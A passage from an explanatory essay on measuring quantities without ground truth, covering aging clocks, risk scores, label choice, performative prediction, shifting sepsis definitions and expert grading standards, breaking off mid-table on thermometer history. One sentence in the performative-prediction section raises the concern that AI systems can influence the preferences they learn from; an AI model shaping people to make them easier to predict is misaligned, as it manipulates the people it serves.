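Death is the most common outside standard for aging clocks. Testing a clock on deaths is not circular, even if its developers trained it on deaths. Suppose researchers build a clock from deaths in one group, fix its formula, and apply it to blood from people in another country. A doctor who doesn't know about the clock records whether each person dies. If people with high scores die sooner than others of the same age, the clock has made a correct prediction that could have been wrong.

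An aging clock has to be tested on people whose data weren't used to build or choose it. If researchers try 50 versions on the same group and publish the one that predicts death best, they have used that group for training, even if they call it a validation group. They also need to account for chronological age, because almost anything that rises with age will predict death in a group of mixed ages.

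Passing shows that a clock contains information about the risk of death, but not that this information is about aging. In the example of two clocks with a shared artifact, S might be the mix of white blood cells, which is related to death. The clocks would then predict death even if they contained nothing of Δ. Smoking also predicts death, but nobody would call the number of cigarettes a person smokes their biological age. One could define biological age as whatever predicts death beyond chronological age, but mortality data can't show that this definition is the right one.

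Successful prediction also doesn't show what happens when someone changes the score. A drug that erased the DNA marks behind GrimAge's smoking estimate would lower a smoker's GrimAge score without repairing their lungs. The clock could predict death accurately in untreated people but be badly wrong about everyone who took the drug. Clinical trials need a clock that is accurate for treated people, and studies that follow only untreated people can't test that.

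According to Borrus and colleagues, a conclusive test would require a treatment that extends healthy life, repeated DNA samples from the people who receive it, and a record of when they die. Researchers could then see whether the people whose clock readings fell lived longer than the others. Nobody can run this test, because nobody has definitively shown that any treatment slows aging enough to extend human life. The lack of such a treatment is also the main reason for wanting a clock.

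## Risk scores: the event is observed, the individual's risk is not

A risk score estimates the probability that something will happen to a person within a certain time, such as a heart attack within ten years. After ten years, a doctor can check whether the person had a heart attack, but nobody can check whether their risk was 12%. About one in eight people with that risk will have a heart attack, so either outcome is compatible with the score.

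Risk scores are an intermediate case. The label is an observed event, but a patient's risk is available only as the output of a model. Clocks that convert mortality risk into years start from the same kind of model output.

### Two calibrated scores for one person

Researchers usually judge a risk score by its calibration and its discrimination. A score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that 20% of the people with a score of 20% have the event. Discrimination is the ability to rank people who will have the event above people who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

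A risk score can have good calibration without good discrimination (measured by AUC), or the reverse. If 10% of a population will have a heart attack, giving everyone a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every prediction from a well-calibrated score leaves its AUC unchanged but ruins its calibration.

Suppose that researchers follow 2,000 people for ten years. Score A uses only their age, and score B uses only whether they smoke.

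| Group | People | Heart attacks | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, non-smokers | 800 | 32 (4%) | 5% | 7.5% |
| Under 60, smokers | 200 | 18 (9%) | 5% | 20% |
| 60 or over, non-smokers | 800 | 88 (11%) | 15% | 7.5% |
| 60 or over, smokers | 200 | 62 (31%) | 15% | 20% |

Both scores are calibrated. Of the 1,000 people under 60, 50 (5%) had a heart attack, and of the 400 smokers, 80 (20%) did. The scores also discriminate about equally well, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.61. But a 50-year-old woman who smokes has a risk of 5% on score A and 20% on score B. If her doctor prescribes a drug to everyone with a risk above 10%, she gets it only if the doctor uses score B.

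A score that used both her age and her smoking would put her risk at 9% and have an AUC of 0.69. It would be a better score, but 9% is also an average, taken over young smokers who differ in blood pressure and family history of heart disease. Adding either of these facts would change her estimated risk again.

### Why there is no single reference class

A person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of events, and nothing about the person determines which group's rate is their risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a student about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate the student's risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail this one. Both estimates are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

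Dawid sees little evidence that a person's estimated risk would settle on one value as researchers took more facts into account. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because each extra fact leaves fewer matching people, until only the person in question is left. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed instead that each event has its own objective tendency to happen, which he called a propensity. Dawid objects that this gives little guidance on how to find the value, except by going back to frequencies in groups.

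Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with a forecaster's probabilities for individual events and asking how outcomes could discredit them. Ordinary calibration is too weak a test. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but useless. Dawid therefore requires forecasts to be calibrated on every subset of days that someone could pick using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. The forecaster who always announces 50% fails this test, because it rains on either all of the odd-numbered days or none of them.

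If two forecasters use the same information and both pass the stricter test, their forecasts must converge over a long sequence of events. Outcomes can therefore almost determine the right probabilities, even though nobody observes a probability. No similar result is known for brain age, where two programs can both predict chronological age well and still disagree about everyone's gap.

However, the result depends on the information the forecaster uses. Score A passes for a forecaster who knows only people's ages but fails for one who also knows who smokes, because its 5% is too low for young smokers. The agreement is also guaranteed only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the numbers for a few particular people and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass whatever happens. Dawid concludes that nobody should judge his forecasts by how well they estimate objective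 individual risks, partly because "there are no such things!"

Dawid would keep risk assessment. If a parole board asked for the risk that a prisoner will be violent, he would offer his own probability, and the board could trust it to the extent that his earlier forecasts had matched outcomes. Ideally, he would use everything known about the prisoner, but detailed forecasts are harder to test because few people are alike in so many ways. He suggests that a court may do better with a cruder score based on a few characteristics, which the law could specify.

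### Equally accurate models that disagree

In practice, models with the same inputs can disagree a lot about an individual's risk, even though Dawid's result might suggest otherwise. Developers have limited data and make different choices, and calibration on average does not prevent such disagreement.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much a patient's estimated risk can vary from one model to another. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, all using the same six predictors, including the patient's age, the size of the tumor and a blood marker. They varied the type of model, how they defined and recorded some of the predictors, and whether the training patients came from a hospital in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. They then applied all the models to the same 100 patients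 from Leuven.

The models discriminated very well, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But even when each model was trained on 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the models' risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. For one patient, they spanned 99 points.

When the researchers kept their choices fixed and changed only the random sample of patients, the average range fell from 22 points with 400 training patients to 4 points with 10,000. When they varied their choices as well, larger samples made little difference. Doctors often use a risk of 10% as the threshold for specialist surgery. On average, 12% of the models trained on 400 patients fell on the opposite side of that threshold from the majority, compared with 11% of those trained on 10,000.

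Some of the spread probably comes from models that suited the Leuven patients badly because they were trained elsewhere. But a hospital that adopts a published model often has the same problem, and it sees only one of the many models the developers could have built. The 10,000-patient samples were synthetic, though variability was similar with real data for samples of 400.

Models can disagree less when their output is only a yes or a no. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Using data on 17,542 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy. The models weighted the risk factors very differently, but on average, two models agreed about 91% of the people, and all 78 agreed about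 nearly 70%.

Singh and Castillo derived a formula for the lowest possible agreement. For 78 models that are right about 65% of the time, roughly the accuracy of their basic model, the minimum is about 54%. Real agreement was much higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people. Rules that Singh and Castillo imposed, such as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise someone's risk, may also have increased agreement.

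The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If an average of 11% of the ovarian cancer models disagree with the majority about surgery, two random models agree on between 80% and 89% of decisions. Models can give a patient very different probabilities and still agree on the decision, because those probabilities often all fall on the same side of the threshold. But about 30% of the released prisoners would get a different prediction from at least one of the 78 models, and these people have some reason to call their result arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that such predictions can be "ultimately determined by a random seed", the number that starts the random steps in training.

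Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk estimate that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with their basic model, this wrongly flagged fewer of the prisoners who did not reoffend (28% instead of 43%) but missed more of those who did (31% instead of 17%). Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which can't be determined from the data.

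Barreñada and colleagues think risk models can still be useful when they disagree. A hospital that follows a good model can get better results for its patients as a group, even if another equally good model would have led it to treat some of them differently. They recommend that doctors tell patients about the uncertainty and use the score to inform a decision rather than dictate it.

### Choosing which event to predict

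Developers have to choose which event to predict, often from many candidates. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* examined 12 systems that warn hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. Between them, the developers used ten outcomes to define "worse", such as death in hospital, an unplanned transfer to intensive care and cardiac arrest. Each system had a single label made up of one to five of these outcomes.

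The choice of event definition sometimes matters little. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* found that cardiovascular disease models defined the event differently, but each performed about as well on slightly different definitions as on its own.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes the best-known case in which the choice mattered a great deal. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, they are applied to about 200 million people a year. The paper examines one widely used algorithm at a large hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients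 in the top 3% of scores for its extra-help program.

The developers had trained the algorithm, which did not use race as an input, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did this well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A check of calibration on cost would have shown little sign of bias.

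But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure and more severe kidney problems. This was because Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than the care of white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to seeing a doctor, such as transport and jobs, and to lower trust and worse treatment once people get there. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem, because the costs themselves differed.

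To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
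|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but by only a few percentage points, while the share of Black patients nearly doubled. Developers who compared the models on accuracy alone would have seen little reason to worry about the label.

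The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company changed the label to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is not ground truth for health needs either. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings are useful because they show the same pattern without depending on a diagnosis, although someone still has to take the measurements.

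A change in the overall share doesn't show how many individuals a new label would affect. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) counted them, using an artificial version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They combined predictions of the three outcomes with every possible set of weights, and found that nearly 5% of patients could be selected or left out depending on the weights. When they used a single outcome and compared all the models that predicted it almost equally well, selection depended on the choice of model for only about 1% to 2% of patients. When the program had room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same whatever the weights.

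### Rearrest and reoffending

Courts and prisons want to know who will commit another crime, but many crimes go undetected, so developers often use rearrest as a proxy label. California's regulations, as quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), describe one tool's risk factors as the "most predictive of recidivism" but state that the tool predicts a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, also relies on rearrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that this carries racial bias from arrest data into the scores.

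Suppose that 30% of the people released in each of two neighborhoods commit another crime. If police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one neighborhood and 30% in the other, the rearrest rates are 18% and 9%. A model that is perfectly calibrated on rearrest will give people in the first neighborhood twice the risk of people in the second, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. Arrests of innocent people also introduce error, as do parole conditions, which affect the chance of rearrest more than the chance of a new crime.

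Reoffending, unlike a brain age, is a fact about the world whether or not anyone records it. So the problem is missing information. Researchers could in principle correct for it if they knew how often police catch reoffenders in each group, but they rarely do.

RisCanvi uses a stricter label, which counts only a new prison sentence that the person begins to serve within five years of release. Assigning this label still takes work, because some people return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a computer program and corrected it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. The stricter label excludes many unproven accusations, but also every crime that didn't lead to prison.

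### How using a score changes the outcome

Once people act on a score, they can change the events that would have tested it. If a hospital gives extra care to patients with high scores and prevents their heart attacks, their scores will seem too high. If parole officers watch people with high scores more closely, they will find more violations, and the scores will seem right.

Some outcomes are never recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing him. Similarly, doctors can confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they decide to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that these missing outcomes can bias both a model's training and estimates of its accuracy.

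Treatment also makes it unclear what a risk refers to. A man deciding whether to have his prostate removed needs to know his risk without surgery, but many of the patients in the training data had surgery. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* updated an existing model to estimate the risk that prostate cancer would spread within five years without surgery. The update moved 7.1% of 709 patients to a higher risk category and 4.5% to a lower one. The original model could be perfectly calibrated for patients who receive the usual treatment and still be wrong for this decision. The new estimates can't be checked directly in men who had surgery, because nobody can observe what would have happened to them without it.

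The theory of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, describes these effects mathematically. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model θ with the smallest average error on data from a fixed distribution D. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, the new theory lets the chosen model influence the data, so the distribution becomes D(θ). A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

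θ* = the θ with the smallest average error on data from D(θ*)

Developers who keep retraining on new data may eventually reach such a model. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of a heart attack without extra care, and each percentage point of predicted risk brings enough care to lower the real risk by half a point. Suppose also that 10% of a group of parolees would be rearrested without extra supervision, and each point of predicted risk brings enough supervision to raise the rearrest rate by half a point. After each round, the developers set each group's prediction to the rate they just observed.

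| Round | Patients: predicted | Patients: observed | Parolees: predicted | Parolees: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both scores end up at 20%, and both are perfectly calibrated. But without any scores, the patients' risk would be three times the parolees'. Calibration alone can't show this difference, because it compares the predictions only with what happened after people acted on them.

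A stable prediction isn't necessarily a good one. The first prediction for the patients was wrong by 15 points, but it led to fewer heart attacks than the accurate one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the outcome, but also showed that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

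Developers could instead account for the prediction's influence and look for the prediction with the smallest average squared error on the data it produces. For these patients that would be 27.5%, although only 16.3% would then have a heart attack. The prediction is badly calibrated, but its error is smaller because the extra care makes heart attacks rarer and so easier to predict. These patients benefit, but a system that can reduce its error by changing people won't always change them for the better. AI systems that influence the preferences they learn from raise the same concern.

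### What outcomes can refute

Despite these problems, risk scores have an important advantage because we can test them against the outcomes of groups. If 1,000 people each have a score of 20%, about 200 of them should have the event, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 25. If only 100 do, and nobody has treated these people differently because of their score, the score is too high for this group.

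The comparison of cardiovascular models found that they consistently overestimated risk in the general population, and recommended recalibrating them and perhaps revising the thresholds for treatment. When two scores disagree about a person, outcomes can also show which is closer, as long as there are enough similar people. One woman's heart attack would be little evidence of whether her risk was 5% or 20%. But in the example, 18 of the 200 smokers under 60 had a heart attack, while score A predicted 10 and score B predicted 40. Both scores were wrong about this group, even though each was calibrated overall.

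Researchers can also test whether acting on a score helps. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a field trial in Johnson County, where a mental health team with limited time wanted to reach people at risk of returning to jail. More than half of the people in the highest-risk group returned within a year, and outreach worked best for those at the highest risk. The score could be useful without the team knowing anyone's true risk, as long as it ranked highest the people whom the team could help most.

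The residual of a first-generation clock can't by itself be refuted this way. A gap of six years doesn't imply any particular number of deaths or diagnoses, so no record of them can show that the gap should have been three years. Researchers can check whether people with larger gaps die sooner. If they don't, that is evidence against interpreting the gap as aging, but it doesn't show that anyone's gap should have been a different number. To test the number, researchers would first have to specify how many deaths to expect among people with a gap of six years, and they would then be testing a risk score.

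## What happens when the definition changes

Many aging researchers now train clocks on deaths instead of dates of birth, which makes the output a risk score, but they still call it biological age. Definitions can also change when the experts who judge a model's answers start judging them differently, or when people come to take the same number to mean something else. Any of these changes can make a patient, a treatment or a model look better or worse even though only the definition has changed.

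### A new label under an old name

Johnson and Shokhirev traced the phrase "biological age" in PubMed, a database of medical papers, back to 1949. Its use climbed in the 2010s, largely because of aging clocks. The label these clocks are trained to predict has since changed from chronological age to the risk of death, and then to the pace of aging.

Suppose a man has his blood tested at 60 with a clock trained on age, which gives 57. At 65 he is tested again with a clock trained on deaths, which gives 69. He seems to have aged 12 years in five. If the laboratory kept his first sample and ran the newer clock on it, the result might be 64, and he would have aged five years in five. A third test with DunedinPACE would give something like 1.1, which he can't subtract from either age.

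The newer clocks predict death better, but that doesn't show that they measure the old quantity more accurately. An average error of three years in predicting age can't be compared directly with a hazard ratio of 1.5 for death.

A new version of a clock can also change the definition. GrimAge's second version includes an estimate of C-reactive protein that the first lacks. If a drug lowered only that estimate, it would reduce trial participants' measured age under version 2 but not under version 1. Version 2 may well predict death better in untreated people, but researchers couldn't tell from that which version was right about the drug.

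Such disagreements occurred in CALERIE, a caloric restriction trial in which some clocks fell and others didn't. They will matter more as clocks become official outcomes. The editorial *Epigenetic clocks* (2026) notes that several trials already use clocks as primary or secondary endpoints, although there is no clear evidence that clocks can reliably track changes caused by treatment.

### Sepsis under several definitions

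The effect of a new label is easier to measure for sepsis, because researchers have applied several definitions to the same patients. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) write in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* that it has no gold standard. Developers therefore use a rule to compute the label from hospital records. To compare several such rules, Bedoya and colleagues had to pick one of them, a public health definition, as the gold standard for the others.

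Under the Sepsis-2 definition, a patient has sepsis if they have an infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing or an abnormal white cell count. Sepsis-3, published in 2016, instead requires an infection and a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of organ failure. Someone with pneumonia, a fever and a fast pulse has sepsis under the older definition but not the newer one, as long as their organs are working.

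In *Monocyte distribution width enhances early sepsis detection in the emergency department*, Crouser, Parrillo and colleagues (2020) applied both the Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3 definitions to 2,158 emergency patients. By Sepsis-2, 385 patients (17.8%) had sepsis, and by Sepsis-3, 243 did (11.3%). The blood marker they studied, the variation in size among one type of white cell, had an AUC of 0.79 for Sepsis-2 and 0.73 for Sepsis-3. The marker's manufacturer sponsored the trial, but that wouldn't explain the difference, since both figures come from the same blood tests.

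Sepsis-3 sometimes gives a higher count than the Sepsis-2 criteria for severe sepsis, which, like Sepsis-3, require organ failure. *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* covered 618 patients in Japan with infections, of whom 530 met the Sepsis-2 criteria for severe sepsis and 569 met Sepsis-3. Nearly all intensive care patients have some organ failure. In *Validation of SeptiCyte RAPID to Discriminate Sepsis from Non-Infectious Systemic Inflammation*, 256 of 267 patients had a SOFA score of at least two, so nearly all of them would meet Sepsis-3 if they had an infection.

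A hospital that changed its definition of sepsis could easily mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in its own performance. *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied several definitions to 286,759 hospital stays in St. Louis. Under Sepsis-1, the original definition, 11.3% of the stays involved sepsis, and 13.6% of those patients died in the hospital. Under Sepsis-3, the figures were 7.5% and 18.8%. A hospital that switched from Sepsis-1 to Sepsis-3 would seem to have prevented a third of its sepsis cases while getting much worse at treating the rest. But Sepsis-3 mostly dropped patients who survived, so the share of all stays in which a patient had sepsis and died barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.4%.

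A model's measured performance also changes with the definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used model from the medical records company Epic on 198,494 hospital visits. They had trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition using their own hospitals' data, and they hid its scores from staff so that the scores couldn't affect care. They checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

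| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on the quality of US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis by the definition in use, averaged here over all possible thresholds. The model ranked patients most accurately under SEP-1, a definition it had never been trained on, but its precision was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 cases are more common. Flagging patients at random would give a precision equal to the share of patients with sepsis. The model's precision was about eight times that for Sepsis-3 and thirteen times for SEP-1.

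If a hospital had tested one version of a model against the Adult Sepsis Event and the next version against SEP-1, it could have reported a rise in AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 even if the two versions were identical.

Sepsis-3 is a single official definition, but it doesn't specify when sepsis begins, which matters a great deal when training a model to predict it. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found three readings in use: the time when the organs start to fail, the time when doctors first suspect an infection, and whichever comes first. They trained three types of model on each reading, using records from one hospital's intensive care units. The worst model had an AUC of 0.844 when sepsis began with the suspicion of infection. The best model had an AUC of 0.829 when it began with whichever event came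 first, so anyone comparing those two results across papers would choose the wrong model.

Most of this difference came from which patients were in the data. Cohen and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of arriving, so the exclusions depended on how onset was interpreted. When they excluded the same patients under every interpretation, the best model's AUC ranged only from 0.829 to 0.851.

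*Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients* looked at 501 people who caught an infection in intensive care. Between 22% and 99% of them counted as having sepsis, depending on minor choices about how to time and interpret organ failure.

### When the experts' standard moves

The rules for sepsis are written down, but where the label is an expert's opinion, two groups of experts can apply different standards without anyone announcing a change. For their 2021 study *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing the radiology department of a large American hospital as its managers evaluated five diagnostic AI tools. All five had been reported to be highly accurate, but they disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them.

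One tool estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands. Its developers used the average reading of three pediatric radiologists as the correct answer, and reported an accuracy of 0.989 for matching such readings to within a year. The hospital compared the tool's estimates with the average reading of two of its own senior radiologists, and they often disagreed. One manager wondered whether the hospital's standards differed slightly from the developers', or whether its radiologists had learned to read the images differently. That was plausible, because bone age is checked against a convention, and radiologists use several atlases and methods, sometimes within one hospital. Nobody confirmed this, however, and the tool may have worked badly on this hospital's images.

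The hospital checked the two breast cancer tools against a weaker standard than their developers had used. The developers had checked one against biopsies and the other against biopsies or a year of follow-up. The hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's judgment, adding laboratory results or three months of follow-up where it had them. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers often couldn't tell which was wrong. The poor results are therefore weaker evidence against these tools than they seem.

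The managers also changed one standard on purpose. A tool for chest X-rays sorted patients into normal and abnormal so that radiologists could see urgent cases first. The managers relabeled cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from abnormal to normal, which changed how many patients moved up the queue. This was reasonable if an enlarged heart is seldom urgent, but it also changed what counted as an error. If the tool had correctly flagged 100 enlarged hearts as abnormal, all of those flags would count as false alarms under the new label.

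Looking at a tool's answers can change the standard. The managers were dismayed by how one tool outlined brain tumors, so they compared its work with an outline by their own expert, then began to argue about that outline too. One of them said the expert's outline was acceptable under the department's protocol, but perhaps the protocol wasn't a good standard.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied nine people who build products with language models as they graded the models' outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed those criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift. Participants added requirements after seeing failures they hadn't anticipated, and reinterpreted existing ones. A study of nine people can't show how common this is or how much it changes scores, but it challenges the idea that graders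 can write down a complete standard before they see any answers.

Drift in a grader's criteria can distort comparisons even if every change is an improvement. Suppose a grader passes 80% of an old system's answers, then decides that padding is a fault. A new system's answers are equally good, and a quarter of those that would have passed are padded, as before. The grader now passes only 60% of the new system's answers, so the new system looks much worse than the old one. Developers face the same problem with their earlier grades when they revise a written standard of conduct for an AI system.

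### When only the interpretation moves

The 60-year-old woman's brain age can stay at 66 while its meaning changes. To the people who trained the model, the six-year gap is a prediction error. Someone studying aging may read it as a sign that her brain is aging fast, and a doctor may read it as a reason to look for disease. Each reading needs its own evidence, and a low average error on healthy people doesn't support the second or third.

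One philosophical criticism of brain-age research is that it has come to treat a statistical deviation as a potential illness without anyone arguing in public that it is one. The brain-age gap starts as a departure from what is typical at a given age. Researchers then find that large gaps are associated with disease, decline and earlier death. They look for the biological processes behind the gaps, and then for ways to stop those processes, as medicine does with a disease.

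The criticism applies to ordinary aging as well as to unusual brains. A brain-age model relies on features that change with age in nearly everyone. Once researchers know that one of these changes does damage, it is hard to justify leaving it untreated just because most 80-year-olds have it. If an effective treatment became common, the feature would no longer change reliably with age and would stop being useful for estimating age.

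A threshold in years isn't enough to define illness, because the share of people beyond it depends on the model's error. The UK Biobank network had an average error of 2.66 years. If healthy people's gaps follow a bell curve around zero, about 7% of those gaps exceed five years. Reducing the average error to two years would cut that to about 2%, so most of the people classed as abnormal would become normal only because the developers had improved their model. A threshold can still work for a single patient if doctors choose it openly and someone has actually gathered the evidence for it.

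The reply works less well for the processes of aging, because almost everyone who lives long enough will cross any fixed threshold of damage. Whether those processes count as disease depends partly on what people want from medicine. That doesn't make it wrong to treat them. People accept treatment for many conditions that are common in old age, and an open debate might well conclude that these processes should be treated too, but measuring the gap can't replace that debate.

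### Learning from a revision or rescuing a claim

Sometimes a definition deserves to be replaced. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of a novel sepsis pre-shock state predicts impending septic shock*, labeled 15,930 intensive care patients under both sepsis definitions. Under Sepsis-2, a patient's status changed 17.2 times on average, as each new pulse reading could move them in or out of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, it changed 1.5 times. A model can hardly predict when a patient will enter a state that they keep entering and leaving, so this instability was a reason to replace Sepsis-2 regardless of which model anyone hoped to promote.

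Stability doesn't prove that Sepsis-3 is right, though. Its organ failure score uses the worst values from the past 24 hours, so it is bound to change slowly, and a rule that used the past week's values would be steadier still. Bedoya and colleagues mention critics who say that Sepsis-3 detects sepsis late. The American SEP-1 measure still uses the older criteria based on signs of inflammation.

The move from clocks trained on age to clocks trained on deaths also looks like learning. The older clocks had a known weakness, and the newer ones made predictions, which could have failed, about deaths among new people. This meets Cronbach and Meehl's requirement that a revised construct be tested on fresh data.

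A rescue can use the same arguments. Suppose a company registers a trial with Horvath's clock as its main outcome, and the clock's reading doesn't change. The company then reports that DunedinPACE fell, and explains that first-generation clocks are out of date. That is true, but it was also true before the trial began, and a company that believed it would have registered DunedinPACE. The fall might still be real, so it is a reason to run a second trial with DunedinPACE as the registered outcome.

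It can be hard to tell which of the two is going on. The managers whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed went ahead with three of the five tools despite the poor results, including the ones for bone age and brain tumors. They reasoned that the existing standards for these tasks were so uncertain that the tools might help improve them. The tools may do so, but if radiologists' readings are too unreliable to count against a bone-age tool, they can't count in its favor either. The accuracy of 0.989 that had attracted the managers was based on readings of the same kind.

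### Keeping results comparable

The easiest safeguard is to name each result after its clock, as Johnson and Shokhirev recommend, and to add a version number. As a compromise, they also suggest calling a clock an "indicator" of biological age. That term is more modest, but it wouldn't show the man with two blood tests that his results came from different clocks. Even a specific name can cover several definitions. Cohen and colleagues compared three readings of onset that all go by the name Sepsis-3, and they published their code, which lets others reproduce each reading exactly.

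Researchers who have kept the original scans or DNA data can run the new version on all of it, so that every result they compare comes from the same version. This is easy for a clock but takes a lot of work for human judgments, because someone has to grade the old answers again. Regrading works best if the graders see old and new answers mixed together without knowing which is which, so that any further drift affects both equally.

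If rescoring everything is impractical, researchers can apply both definitions to a sample and use the overlap to link the two series. The sample has to come from the same kind of patients as the series. Sepsis-3 gave 37% fewer cases than Sepsis-2 in the American emergency departments, but 7% more than the Sepsis-2 definition of severe sepsis in the Japanese intensive care units. *Accuracy of the Identification and Prognosis Prediction of SOFA-Based Sepsis-3*, which covered 481 emergency patients with confirmed infections, reported 18% more cases under Sepsis-3 than under Sepsis-2. A hospital that used a conversion factor from another study could get even the direction of the change wrong.

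An overlap sample is also more useful for converting totals than for converting individual diagnoses. In St. Louis, only 7,763 of the 12,494 patients who met the Adult Sepsis Event definition also met Sepsis-3. A correction factor could make the yearly counts match, but the other 4,731 patients would still have sepsis under one definition and not the other.

Researchers can best protect a trial by fixing the outcome in advance, including the version of the clock, the way the laboratory processes the samples and the size of change that would count as success. The drawback is that a better clock may appear before a long trial ends. The researchers can report the new clock as well, as long as they report the registered one first and say when they added the other. They can also register outcomes such as deaths, strokes or hospital stays, which would stay comparable even if every clock in the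 trial had been replaced by the time it finished.

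## How a quantity can gain independent support

Temperature once had the same problem as biological age. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another, but they needed a thermometer to put a number on it, and nobody had true temperatures to check a thermometer against. Physicists still developed a quantity that almost everyone trusts, and how they did it suggests what evidence biological age would need.

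### Thermometers that disagreed

A mercury thermometer converts the height of a column of mercury into a temperature using a rule, for example that mercury expands by the same amount with each degree. Testing the rule would require comparing heights with true temperatures, but only thermometers supply temperatures. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) explains that, in general, testing a theory about a quantity requires a reliable way to measure it, and judging whether a measurement is reliable requires a theory about the quantity.

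The choice of liquid made a large difference. Suppose a maker marks 0 °C where ice melts and 100 °C where water boils, then divides the space between them evenly. Thermometers with different liquids will agree at those two points but not in between. Lecture notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, give these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
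| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
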